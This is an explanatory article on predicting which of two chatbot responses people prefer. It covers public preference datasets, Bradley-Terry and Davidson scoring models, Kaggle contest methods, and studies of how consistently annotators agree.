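# Predicting which chatbot response people prefer, and why their preferences are hard to label

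## What is preference prediction, and where do the labels come from?

Preference prediction means forecasting which of two chatbot responses a person will choose. Machine-learning models trained on records of earlier choices make the forecasts. Chatbot developers use the same kind of records to tune their systems toward responses people like.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes one such record in its guidelines for the paid annotators of an NVIDIA dataset. The prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis, how light intensity affects it, and how plants have adapted to changes in light. Response A uses a numbered list, bullet points and a closing paragraph, while Response B covers much the same ground in three short paragraphs. The label is "A is slightly better than B", on the grounds that both are correct but A has the better style and formatting and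 adds some facts. Under the same guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter response when two responses tie on everything else, so an annotator who saw no value in A's lists and extra facts could have defended the opposite label.

A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, A and B, and the label is an annotator's choice between them. Predicting the label is a supervised learning problem, in which a developer shows a model many labeled pairs and adjusts it until its predictions match the labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write the training data as triples (*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻): a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. At test time the model receives the prompt and both responses and has to predict which one was chosen, usually by giving a probability to each.

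The target in preference prediction is the response someone chose, and people sometimes choose badly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes the AI company Anthropic's early preference data, reports that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A model that predicted those choices would do well at preference prediction, even though the links were broken.

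### Why people compare responses instead of marking them

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare two responses instead of marking each out of ten, because one person's seven is another person's five. They explain that they had too many users to hold everyone to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two responses is better.

Marks are also coarse, so they can miss preferences between responses. The NVIDIA researchers had annotators rate the two responses in a pair on a five-point scale and also compare them directly. The two methods mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness marks. But when two responses had received the same helpfulness mark, Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

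Comparisons also lose information. A label of "A" doesn't show whether the responses were both excellent or both poor, and as Oprea and Bâra point out, it compresses a judgement about correctness, safety, politeness and clarity into a single signal. For this reason, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, argued for marks. If annotators rate verbosity separately from helpfulness, a model can learn to tell the two apart, while a model trained only on choices may treat length as a sign of quality. They also note that scores learned from comparisons can only be compared between responses to the same prompt, because adding the same amount to every score for that prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

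Comparisons still became the usual data for tuning chatbots. The developer first builds a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The developer trains it to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. The developer then adjusts the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until its responses earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that no such check exists for whether a story is engaging, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring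 human specialists to label data.

### Voters and paid annotators

Labels come mainly from two kinds of people. The first are volunteers on Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and either votes for one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

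These voters get no instructions on what to look for, and voting is optional. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the Arena data therefore reflect users' own decisions to use the site and to vote. People who read both responses and leave without voting do not appear in the data, and they may leave more often when the responses are hard to choose between.

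Paid annotators usually judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote. More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and annotators hired through the labelling company Scale AI assessed the responses. Wang and colleagues later gave annotators several pages of instructions for comparing responses. The instructions told them to put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to search the internet when unsure of a fact. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" when the responses did not differ in instruction following or correctness, and "much better" in cases such as one correct and one incorrect response.

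The two kinds of label measure slightly different things. An Arena voter knows what the prompt was for and can tell whether a response met that need, but may not notice a false statement in it. A paid annotator has to guess at the need, but has a rubric and time to check the response. Because the annotator follows the rubric, a paid label partly reflects the developer's priorities. For example, a well-formatted response that ignores an instruction should lose under the rubric even if the annotator likes it.

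Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") falls between the two. Its annotators were paid, but they wrote their own messages to the models and mostly used their own idea of what "helpful" meant, with a reminder that lying is not helpful. At each turn, the annotator saw two responses and picked one to continue with. Bai and colleagues selected annotators by the quality of their writing, because they expected people who hold interesting conversations to also judge them well. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

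### The main public datasets

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Annotators per pair | Choices open to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | about 162,000 | 1 | A or B, with a strength that the dataset ignores |
| Arena releases (2024–2025) | about 55,000, 100,000 and 140,000 | 1 | A, B, tie, both bad; no strength |
| MultiPref (2024) | about 10,000 | 4 | A or B, slightly or significantly better; tie |
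| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 | 3 to 5 | a mark from 0 to 4 for each response |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 | 3 to 5 | A or B, at three strengths; neither valid; no tie |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | 3 to 5 | A or B, at three strengths; neither valid; no tie |

HH-RLHF consists of two collections. In about 118,000 of its comparisons, the worker chose the more helpful response. In the other 44,000, the worker was trying to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so anyone who trains a model on both collections has to reverse the labels in the second.

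The first Arena release accompanied a prediction contest that LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, held with the competition platform Kaggle. The second covers June to August 2024. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that the third contains 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. Some of these votes come from the same conversation, because an interface introduced in May 2025 lets users continue after voting. The site then picks two new models and gives both the winning response as context. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, reported that around 70% of votes were the first in their session and that one session had 118 votes.

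MultiPref is much smaller, but four people labelled every pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiPref's 189 annotators were recruited through the website Prolific. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Three of them rated each response, and two more were added when the first three ratings were far apart, so each response had 3.41 raters on average. Because HelpSteer2 contains ratings of individual responses, researchers derive preferences by subtracting one response's rating from the other's. Equal ratings count as a tie, and a larger difference counts as a stronger preference. HelpSteer3-Preference extends direct comparisons to science, programming and 13 languages other than English. It used more than 6,400 annotators, some of whom needed a relevant degree or work experience.

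Ties are common where annotators can declare them. Of the 7,738 Arena records counted in *DIAL* (2026), 2,771 went to A, 2,659 to B, 814 to a tie and 1,494 to "both bad". Nearly 30% of these votes have no winner, and researchers handle them differently. *DIAL* leaves them out of its main analysis. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* counts a tie as half a win for each side and keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaged version of the third release, also counts a tie as half a win but treats "both bad" as a loss for both models. These choices alone can produce different results from the same votes.

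Several of these datasets also omit many of the pairs that annotators found closest. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, because they thought these pairs would add noise to training. They had already removed another 10% because the annotators disagreed too much. These steps make sense for getting a clean training signal, but they also make the remaining labels look more consistent than the annotators were. Zhang and colleagues have since released the individual HelpSteer2 annotations for about 12,000 pairs, including those with high disagreement.

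### Four measures

Two of the standard measures score a predictor, and two describe how far people match each other.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the predictor picks the response that the annotator chose. Random guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy doesn't depend on the predictor's confidence, so predictions of 51% for A and 99% for A count equally.

Log loss is the average, over all pairs, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label that occurred. Lower is better. If *h* is 1 when the annotator chose A and 0 when the annotator chose B, and *p* is the predicted probability of A, the loss on one pair is −(*h* log *p* + (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*)). A predictor that gives A an 80% chance has a loss of 0.22 if the annotator chooses A and 1.61 if the annotator chooses B. Predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.69. When a tie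 is a third possible label, giving all three labels equal probability results in a log loss of 1.10, so log losses from two-way and three-way versions of the task are not comparable.

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators, or one annotator on two occasions, choose the same response. If two people label the same 100 pairs and match on 70, their agreement is 70%. Two people choosing by coin toss would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for these chance matches by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

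For labels with several levels, the NVIDIA datasets and MultiPref use a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between the two labels. On HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scale, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. A weighted kappa can therefore be high even when annotators often differ by one level, so it isn't directly comparable to an unweighted kappa.

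### One label per pair

HH-RLHF and the three Arena releases together contain roughly 450,000 pairs with one label each. The datasets with several annotators per pair contain about 60,000 pairs in total. A predictor trained on public data therefore learns mostly from pairs that one person judged once.

Suppose 95 out of 100 people would choose response A in one pair, and 52 out of 100 would choose A in another. If one person judges each pair, the most likely result is that both are labeled "A". The dataset then doesn't show that people clearly prefer A in the first pair but are almost evenly split on the second. Researchers can't recover this difference by pooling votes from different rows, because Arena users write their own prompts and, according to Stanford AIMS Lab, the same prompt almost never recurs with another pair of models.

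Strength ratings are a partial substitute. They show how sure one annotator was, which may be a poor guide to how another would choose, and they depend on who does the labelling. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly answered "better", while those from Translated more often answered "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies may have trained their annotators differently, though Translated's annotators may also have had easier prompts, for which the responses were closer in quality.

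Asking more people helps directly, but a few labels per pair don't reliably show how divided people are. If people are evenly split between two responses, four independent annotators will still all agree one time in eight. If 80% of people prefer response A, all four will agree only about 41% of the time.

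## How is a model trained to predict the preferred response?

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on labeled preference pairs. Their main design choice is whether the model processes the two responses separately or together.

### Scoring models and joint classifiers

A scoring model rates one response at a time, as the reward models used in RLHF do. To predict a label, a developer runs the model on each response and converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that one response is preferred over the other.

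A joint classifier takes the prompt and both responses as one text and returns a probability for each possible label. In Zhou's contest-winning classifier, which has a public model card, the text contains the user's question, then "Answer A", then "Answer B". The language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, and a small final layer turns the last token's list into three numbers, one each for A, B and a tie. The last token's list can carry information about both responses because that token comes after them. A softmax function then makes the three numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1. A scoring model can use the same network with one response in the text and one output instead of three.

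Unlike a scoring model, a joint classifier can give a tie its own probability and use differences between the responses. For example, if two responses to an arithmetic question give different totals, at least one must be wrong, but a model can detect this only if it reads both.

Scores also force preferences into a ranking, because score gaps add up. If response A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A scores 2 more than C, so no set of scores can describe people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

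Preferences between whole chatbots seem to break this kind of rule. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) tabulates how often Arena users preferred each of several chatbots to each of the others. The results didn't fit a total ordering, although GPT-4 beat every other selected chatbot more than half the time. This is only weak evidence about responses to a single prompt, because the table pools votes on many prompts. Three chatbots could beat one another in a circle because they are good at different tasks, even if people rank the responses to each prompt consistently.

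A joint classifier's prediction can depend on which response comes first. Li (2024) measured this effect in *pairjudge*, the documentation for a software library that trains such classifiers. Li trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 16,000 Arena pairs and tested it on 2,000 others in both orders. The predicted label changed on 29.2% of them. A scoring model avoids this problem because it scores each response separately, so swapping the responses only changes the sign of the score gap.

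Reward modelling needs scores because RLHF training requires a number for how good each of the chatbot's responses is. A joint classifier can't supply that number without a second response, and its output then depends on which one the developer picked. Scores also reduce the computation needed to choose among many responses. Scoring 16 responses takes 16 runs of the model, while comparing every pair takes 120 runs, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders, and the comparisons might not produce a single winner. Li therefore recommends a scoring model for RLHF and a joint classifier for comparing two particular responses, especially when the data contain ties.

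### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing it equals its share of the pair's combined strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people choose A 75% of the time. A network's scores can be negative, so developers use the exponential of the score as the strength. Let *a* and *b* be the two scores and *d* = *a* − *b* the score gap. Then

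P(A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)) = σ(*d*),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Gaps of 0.2, 1 and 2 give about 0.55, 0.73 and 0.88.

The training loss follows from this formula. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*. In a training triple (*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻), the response *y*⁺ is the one the annotator chose, so the model's probability for the recorded label is σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)). If the labels are independent of each other, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these values, and training should make that product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and averaging gives a quantity to minimize:

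loss = −average of log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

This is the ordinary two-way log loss, with the chosen response always written first.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair pushes on the scores. This push equals 1 − σ(*d*), the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, where *d* is now the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The push is 0.12 if the chosen response leads by 2 and 0.88 if it trails by 2. Training therefore puts the most weight on labels that contradict the current scores, whether the model was wrong or the annotator clicked the wrong button. For this reason, some researchers have proposed modified losses that allow for wrong labels.

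Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 55 of them choose A. The loss on those 100 labels is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.55, which means a score gap of 0.2. But most public datasets have one label per pair, so there are no opposing labels to limit the gap. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows in favor of the chosen response, even if people in general are almost evenly split.

The network uses the same weights for every pair, so the other pairs limit how large the gap between two responses' scores can grow. If annotators chose the more detailed response in 55% of a large number of similar pairs, the model can lower its total loss by scoring the more detailed response about 0.2 higher. Its probability for any one pair is therefore an estimate based on similar pairs, and it will be poor if the network groups the wrong pairs together.

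The same formula can rank whole chatbots, with one score per chatbot instead of one per response. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, lists it among the methods Arena uses to estimate its rankings. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a model to predict, from the prompt alone, which of two named chatbots will win. On 41,507 held-out Arena comparisons among 34 chatbots, the model's log loss was lower than that of a single leaderboard applied to every prompt, and it fell further as the training data grew. Because the model doesn't use the responses, its prediction stays the same even when a usually strong chatbot gives a bad one.

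### Adding ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, so a developer whose data contain ties has to drop them, split them or extend the formula.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes another ranking of chatbots, codes each human rating as 0, 0.5 or 1. If a tie counts as 0.5, its loss is half the loss when A is preferred plus half the loss when B is preferred, or −½ log σ(*d*) − ½ log σ(−*d*). This loss is lowest when *d*, the gap between the two scores, is zero, so training on ties moves the scores closer together. That is sensible, but the model still cannot predict that a label will be a tie.

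The statistician Roger Davidson proposed an extension in 1970 that does predict ties. It gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths. After simplification, the three probabilities are

P(A) = exp(*d*/2) / *Z*, P(tie) = ν / *Z*, P(B) = exp(−*d*/2) / *Z*,

with *Z* = exp(*d*/2) + exp(−*d*/2) + ν. The number ν sets how common ties are, and the developer estimates it from the data together with the scores. Setting ν to zero gives back the Bradley-Terry model. The table below uses ν = 1, which makes all three labels equally likely when the scores are equal.

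| Score gap | Bradley-Terry: P(A) | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B | Davidson: P(A) | P(tie) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Among pairs that don't end in a tie, Davidson's model predicts the same split between A and B as Bradley-Terry. It also predicts that ties become less likely as the gap between the two responses' scores widens.

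However, the chance of a tie depends only on the gap. Two copies of the same text have a gap of zero, as do two very different essays that people like equally, so the model predicts ties equally often for both pairs. Annotators presumably call the copies a tie much more often. The model also can't distinguish "both good" from "both bad", since two excellent responses can have the same gap as two useless ones. A joint classifier takes both texts as input and can learn these differences if they appear in the training data.

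### Why log loss penalizes overconfidence

Suppose that people choose A over B by 55 to 45. A predictor that gives A probability *p* has an expected log loss of

−0.55 log *p* − 0.45 log(1 − *p*).

The expected loss is about 0.69 at *p* = 0.55 and about 1.09 at *p* = 0.9. The second is much worse than the 0.69 that a predictor would get by ignoring the responses and always answering 50%. Both 0.55 and 0.9 favor A, so both have an expected pairwise accuracy of 55%. The loss is higher at 0.9 because of the 45 people in 100 who choose B. Each of them adds 2.30 to the total loss at *p* = 0.9, compared with 0.80 at *p* = 0.55.

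Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives *p* = 0.55. The same calculation works for any split, so a predictor's expected log loss is lowest when it predicts the true rate at which people choose A. Training on log loss therefore pushes a model to learn how divided people are, even though each label records only one choice.

A predictor can improve very little on guessing when a pair is close. Knowing that people would split 55 to 45 lowers the expected loss from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to 0.688, while knowing that they would split 95 to 5 lowers it to about 0.20. A predictor can gain most of its advantage over guessing on the clear pairs and then lose much of it by being too confident on the close ones.

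### The 2024 LMSYS contest

In 2024, LMSYS ran a Kaggle contest to predict Arena votes, with entries scored by log loss. It offered $100,000 in prizes and described the task as a possible testbed for reward modelling. The data came from more than 70 chatbots. *LoRA-LiteE* (Yang, Tao and Fan, 2024) reports 57,477 training pairs, and LMSYS planned a hidden test set of 25,000 conversations. For each test pair, an entry had to give three probabilities that added up to 1, for A, B and a tie. Guessing one third for each scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

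The best entries didn't improve on that by much. The contest tracker CLIST lists log losses of 0.99 for 79th place and 1.09 for 1,231st place among 1,849 teams. A log loss of 0.99 means the entry gave the actual label a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean), compared with 33% for a uniform guess. These scores alone don't show how much of the remaining loss came from weak predictors and how much from voters who would have disagreed about the same pair.

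Li's team came fourth with a joint classifier built on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with nine billion parameters. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In *LMSYS*, the notes published with the contest code, Li reports that Gemma did significantly better than the slightly smaller Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models.

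Training had two phases. The team first trained a classifier on about 88,000 human-labeled pairs, the official data plus 33,000 additional pairs. They then used it to generate labels, called pseudo-labels, for 30,000 conversations from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose own ratings come from a language model. Finally, they trained a new classifier from scratch on the human labels and pseudo-labels together. On four data-center GPUs, the first phase took about 10 hours and the second about 15.

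The pseudo-labels kept all three of the first classifier's probabilities. If it gave a pair 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for a tie, the second classifier learned to reproduce those numbers. A human label of "A" would not have shown how close the two responses were. Li calls this two-phase procedure a decisive part of the gap between a good model and a medal-winning one. But the pseudo-labels contain only what the first classifier inferred from the human labels, including its mistakes.

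The team limited the classifier's input to 2,048 tokens in training and 3,072 in testing, so long conversations had to be shortened. Simply cutting off the end could remove response B entirely, leaving nothing to compare with response A. The team instead added the rounds of a conversation one at a time until a round no longer fitted. If at least 80 tokens remained, they gave 20% of that space to the round's prompt and 40% to each response, and marked every cut with dots. Otherwise, they dropped that round and everything after it.

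At test time the team ran the classifier on each pair in both orders, switched the second run's probabilities for A and B back to their original positions, and averaged the two results. This guarantees that the final prediction doesn't depend on the order, but it doubles the computation. In Li's experiment with the half-billion-parameter model, averaging lowered the log loss only from 1.050 to 1.046 and left accuracy at about 45%. The gain was small even though switching the order changed the classifier's prediction on nearly three pairs in ten, probably because it had no strong prediction in either order for many of those pairs.

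The team also replaced the classifier's output in two special cases. When one response was empty, they gave the other an 88% chance of winning. When the responses were identical, they gave a tie an 88% chance and each response 6%, because some voters pick a winner even then. If voters label 88% of identical pairs as ties and split the rest evenly between the two responses, these probabilities have an expected loss of 0.45. Giving a tie a 99.8% chance would raise the expected loss to 0.83.

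Another entrant's notes, *This Repo is for Kaggle*, describe a different way to get three probabilities. That team asked the language model to choose the better response by answering A, B or, for a tie, C, and used the probabilities it gave to those three letters. They then made the predictions slightly less confident by dividing the model's raw outputs by 1.03, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. In a two-way choice, this would turn a 90% prediction into about 89.4%.

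*Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, a review by Golubev, an engineer who finished 33rd, describes the winner's method as distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large model's probabilities. The winner divided the data into five parts and trained a model of about 70 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-70B or Qwen2-72B, five times, leaving out a different part each time. For each of these five folds, the winner then trained a Gemma-2-9B model to match the large model's predictions, and averaged the LoRA matrices of the five Gemma models to make a single model.

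The small models learned by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the large model's probabilities and their own. If the large model gives label *j* probability *t*ⱼ and the small one gives it *p*ⱼ, the divergence is the sum over the three labels of *t*ⱼ log(*t*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ). It is zero when the probabilities match, and it becomes large when *p*ⱼ is close to zero for a label with a high *t*ⱼ. Like Li's pseudo-labels, the large model's probabilities replace a single recorded vote with an estimate of how voters would divide. Averaging the five Gemma models produced a final classifier that took no more compute to run than one of them.

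### Two contests with different labels

Later contests changed the set of possible labels, which changed what a good predictor had to do.

| | LMSYS contest (2024) | WSDM Cup (2025) | ELOQUENT task (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Arena voters | Arena voters | 15 hired annotators |
| Languages | mixed | many | English |
| Labels | A, B, tie | A, B | A, B, both good, both bad |
| Judgements per pair | 1 | 1 | 5, one per criterion |
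| Measure | log loss | accuracy | accuracy |
| Uniform guess | 1.10 | 50% | 25% |

The WSDM Cup ran from November 2024 to February 2025 with a $50,000 prize fund. Its organizers at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, wanted efficient models that could replace people in rating chatbot responses in many languages. They noted that existing language models, when simply prompted for a preference, tend to favor the response shown first, longer responses, and their own output.

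Because ties were gone and entries were scored on accuracy, entrants did not need well-calibrated probabilities. In *Kaggle_WSDMCup_Multilingual_Chatbot_Arena*, ohmatheus dropped tied votes from the training data and trained on both orders of each pair, switching the order with each pass through the data. This teaches the model to ignore the order of the responses, whereas Li's team removed the effect of order after training by averaging.

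*Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that required more detail about each preference, run as part of a European evaluation campaign for language technology. Annotators judged 1,242 pairs of responses separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. An optional second part of the task required predictors to explain their choices.

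In an example from the ELOQUENT Lab, the prompt is a question about the capital of Australia. Response A is a one-sentence answer, and response B adds several paragraphs about Canberra. The annotator preferred A for relevance and naturalness because it was direct, and for truthfulness because B included a wrong date. The annotator labeled safety "both good" and preferred A on overall quality.

The top-ranked entry used a one-billion-parameter Llama model without fine-tuning and had an average accuracy of 57.0% over the five criteria. For each new pair, the system retrieved similar labeled examples, summarized them and put them in the prompt. Its accuracy was 94.2% on safety and 75.2% on truthfulness, but only 39.4% on overall quality. The organizers' baseline, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple prompt, averaged 29.7% but reached 49.6% on overall quality, higher than any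 entry. A late entry, which the organizers didn't rank, averaged 53.9% but had 10.1% on overall quality, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The high safety scores are probably weak evidence of skill. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) extended the dataset to 2,205 pairs in seven languages, labelled A, B or tie. Ties made up 94.6% of the safety judgements and 72.4% of the truthfulness judgements, but only 13.8% of those on overall quality. If the English test data had similar proportions, a system could have matched the winner's safety score by answering "both good" every time. In the larger benchmark, always giving the most common label was right 66.0% of the time on average, while the best of twelve LLM judges was right 68.8% of the time.

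A model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce preferences that differ by criterion. In 225 of the 2,205 pairs, or about 10%, annotators preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another. Predicting both judgements requires a separate score for each criterion, and combining those scores into one reward requires deciding how much each criterion should count.

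## How consistently do people choose?

In published tests, two people who judge the same pair of chatbot responses choose the same one between 56% and 77% of the time, compared with about 50% if they chose at random. People also change some of their own choices when they see a pair again. Most public datasets record only one person's choice for each pair, made once, so a predictor's training labels contain both kinds of inconsistency.

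### Agreement between people

In one of the earliest measurements for chatbots, from the HH-RLHF project in 2022, Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 test pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers' labels 63% of the time. This is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, not among crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues called the result poor compared with similar projects. The dataset left out the weakest preferences, which should have made agreement easier. But Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

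OpenAI reported higher agreement in the same year for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group that labeled none of it agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), even though its members had not taken the screening test the first group passed. Researchers in an earlier project on summarizing text had agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room, whereas Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" meant. This difference may explain part of the gap between the companies' figures.

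When annotators can declare a tie, much of their disagreement is about whether there is a winner. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public on 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 77%.

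*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern among five people who judged 120 pairs of answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works for any number of annotators, was 0.47. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.68. The researchers dropped a sixth annotator from these figures because that person agreed less with the other five than the five agreed with each other.

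Most of the recent multi-annotator datasets come with kappas instead of percentages. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They also found that in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators favored opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to differences in taste or in how people read the prompt.

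### Why these figures are hard to compare

If A and B are equally common choices, HH-RLHF's 63% agreement is equivalent to an unweighted kappa of 0.26, almost identical to MultiPref's 0.268. HelpSteer2's kappa is higher. These figures don't show whether one dataset's annotators were more consistent than another's, because the datasets differ in the choices people could make, how researchers scored a mismatch, who judged the pairs, and which pairs they judged.

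*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of MultiPref's labels were ties. If one annotator calls a tie and the other finds A slightly better, their labels count as a complete disagreement in a simple percentage, but only a small one in a weighted kappa. If both choose A, one "slightly" and the other "significantly", they agree fully by the percentage but only partly by the weighted kappa.

HelpSteer2 derives each preference by subtracting one response's mark from the other's. The difference combines the errors in both marks and removes whatever the two responses have in common. Annotators may agree that both responses are good but disagree about which is better, so kappa can be much higher for the marks than for the preferences derived from them.

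Judges also differ in expertise. Two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers labeled each pair of responses in MultiPref. An expert who spots a mistake in a response may disagree with a crowdworker who misses it, even if both want a correct answer.

The choice of pairs can affect agreement more than any of this. If people agree 90% of the time on half of a dataset's pairs and 55% of the time on the other half, overall agreement is 72.5%. If the developer removes the second half, agreement rises to 90%, although nobody's judgments have changed.

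HelpSteer2 shows how much measured agreement can change during data collection. Wang and colleagues began with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness marks. They then clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three marks in closest agreement when there were more than three. The kappa rose to 0.706. It reached 0.791 after they dropped pairs on which annotators' helpfulness marks still differed by more than two points. The final dataset excludes about half of the annotations. Some of the improvement therefore came from deleting annotations that disagreed, and some from better instructions. Zhang and colleagues' lower figure of 0.389 includes pairs that the published dataset leaves out.

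Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Direct comparison, the lack of a tie option and the use of specialists could each have raised the kappa, so the gap between 0.389 and 0.890 is weak evidence of how much more consistent the HelpSteer3-Preference annotators were.

### Agreement of people with themselves

Two people may disagree about which response is better because they want different things, or because one of them would have answered differently on another day. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing the same person the same pair of responses twice.

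*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of how consistently people choose. In the main study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

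Participants had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Switching from "much" to "slightly" did not count as a change if they still preferred the same response. Switching to "about the same" apparently did, so some of the other 32% may not be reversals.

People who had first said "much better" chose the same side again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), and those who had said "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). This sample is too small to establish a difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −7 to +37 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the 75 comparisons as independent when they came from only ten people. It still makes sense that weak preferences would be less stable, and the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

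Even the overall figure is rough, with an interval of about 57% to 77%. It also may not apply to ordinary preference pairs. For each person, the researchers picked the 15 pairs out of 100 in which personal information changed the response most. A visible difference should make choosing easier, but how personal a response should be is a matter of taste, and people may not have a settled view on it.

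The 68% self-agreement in the memory study falls within the range of agreement between different people, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different pairs and treated ties differently. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on the same material, using scores for individual answers. Annotators agreed with themselves moderately more than with each other. When they rescored duplicated test questions, knowingly or not, they gave the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between two different annotators was 0.59.

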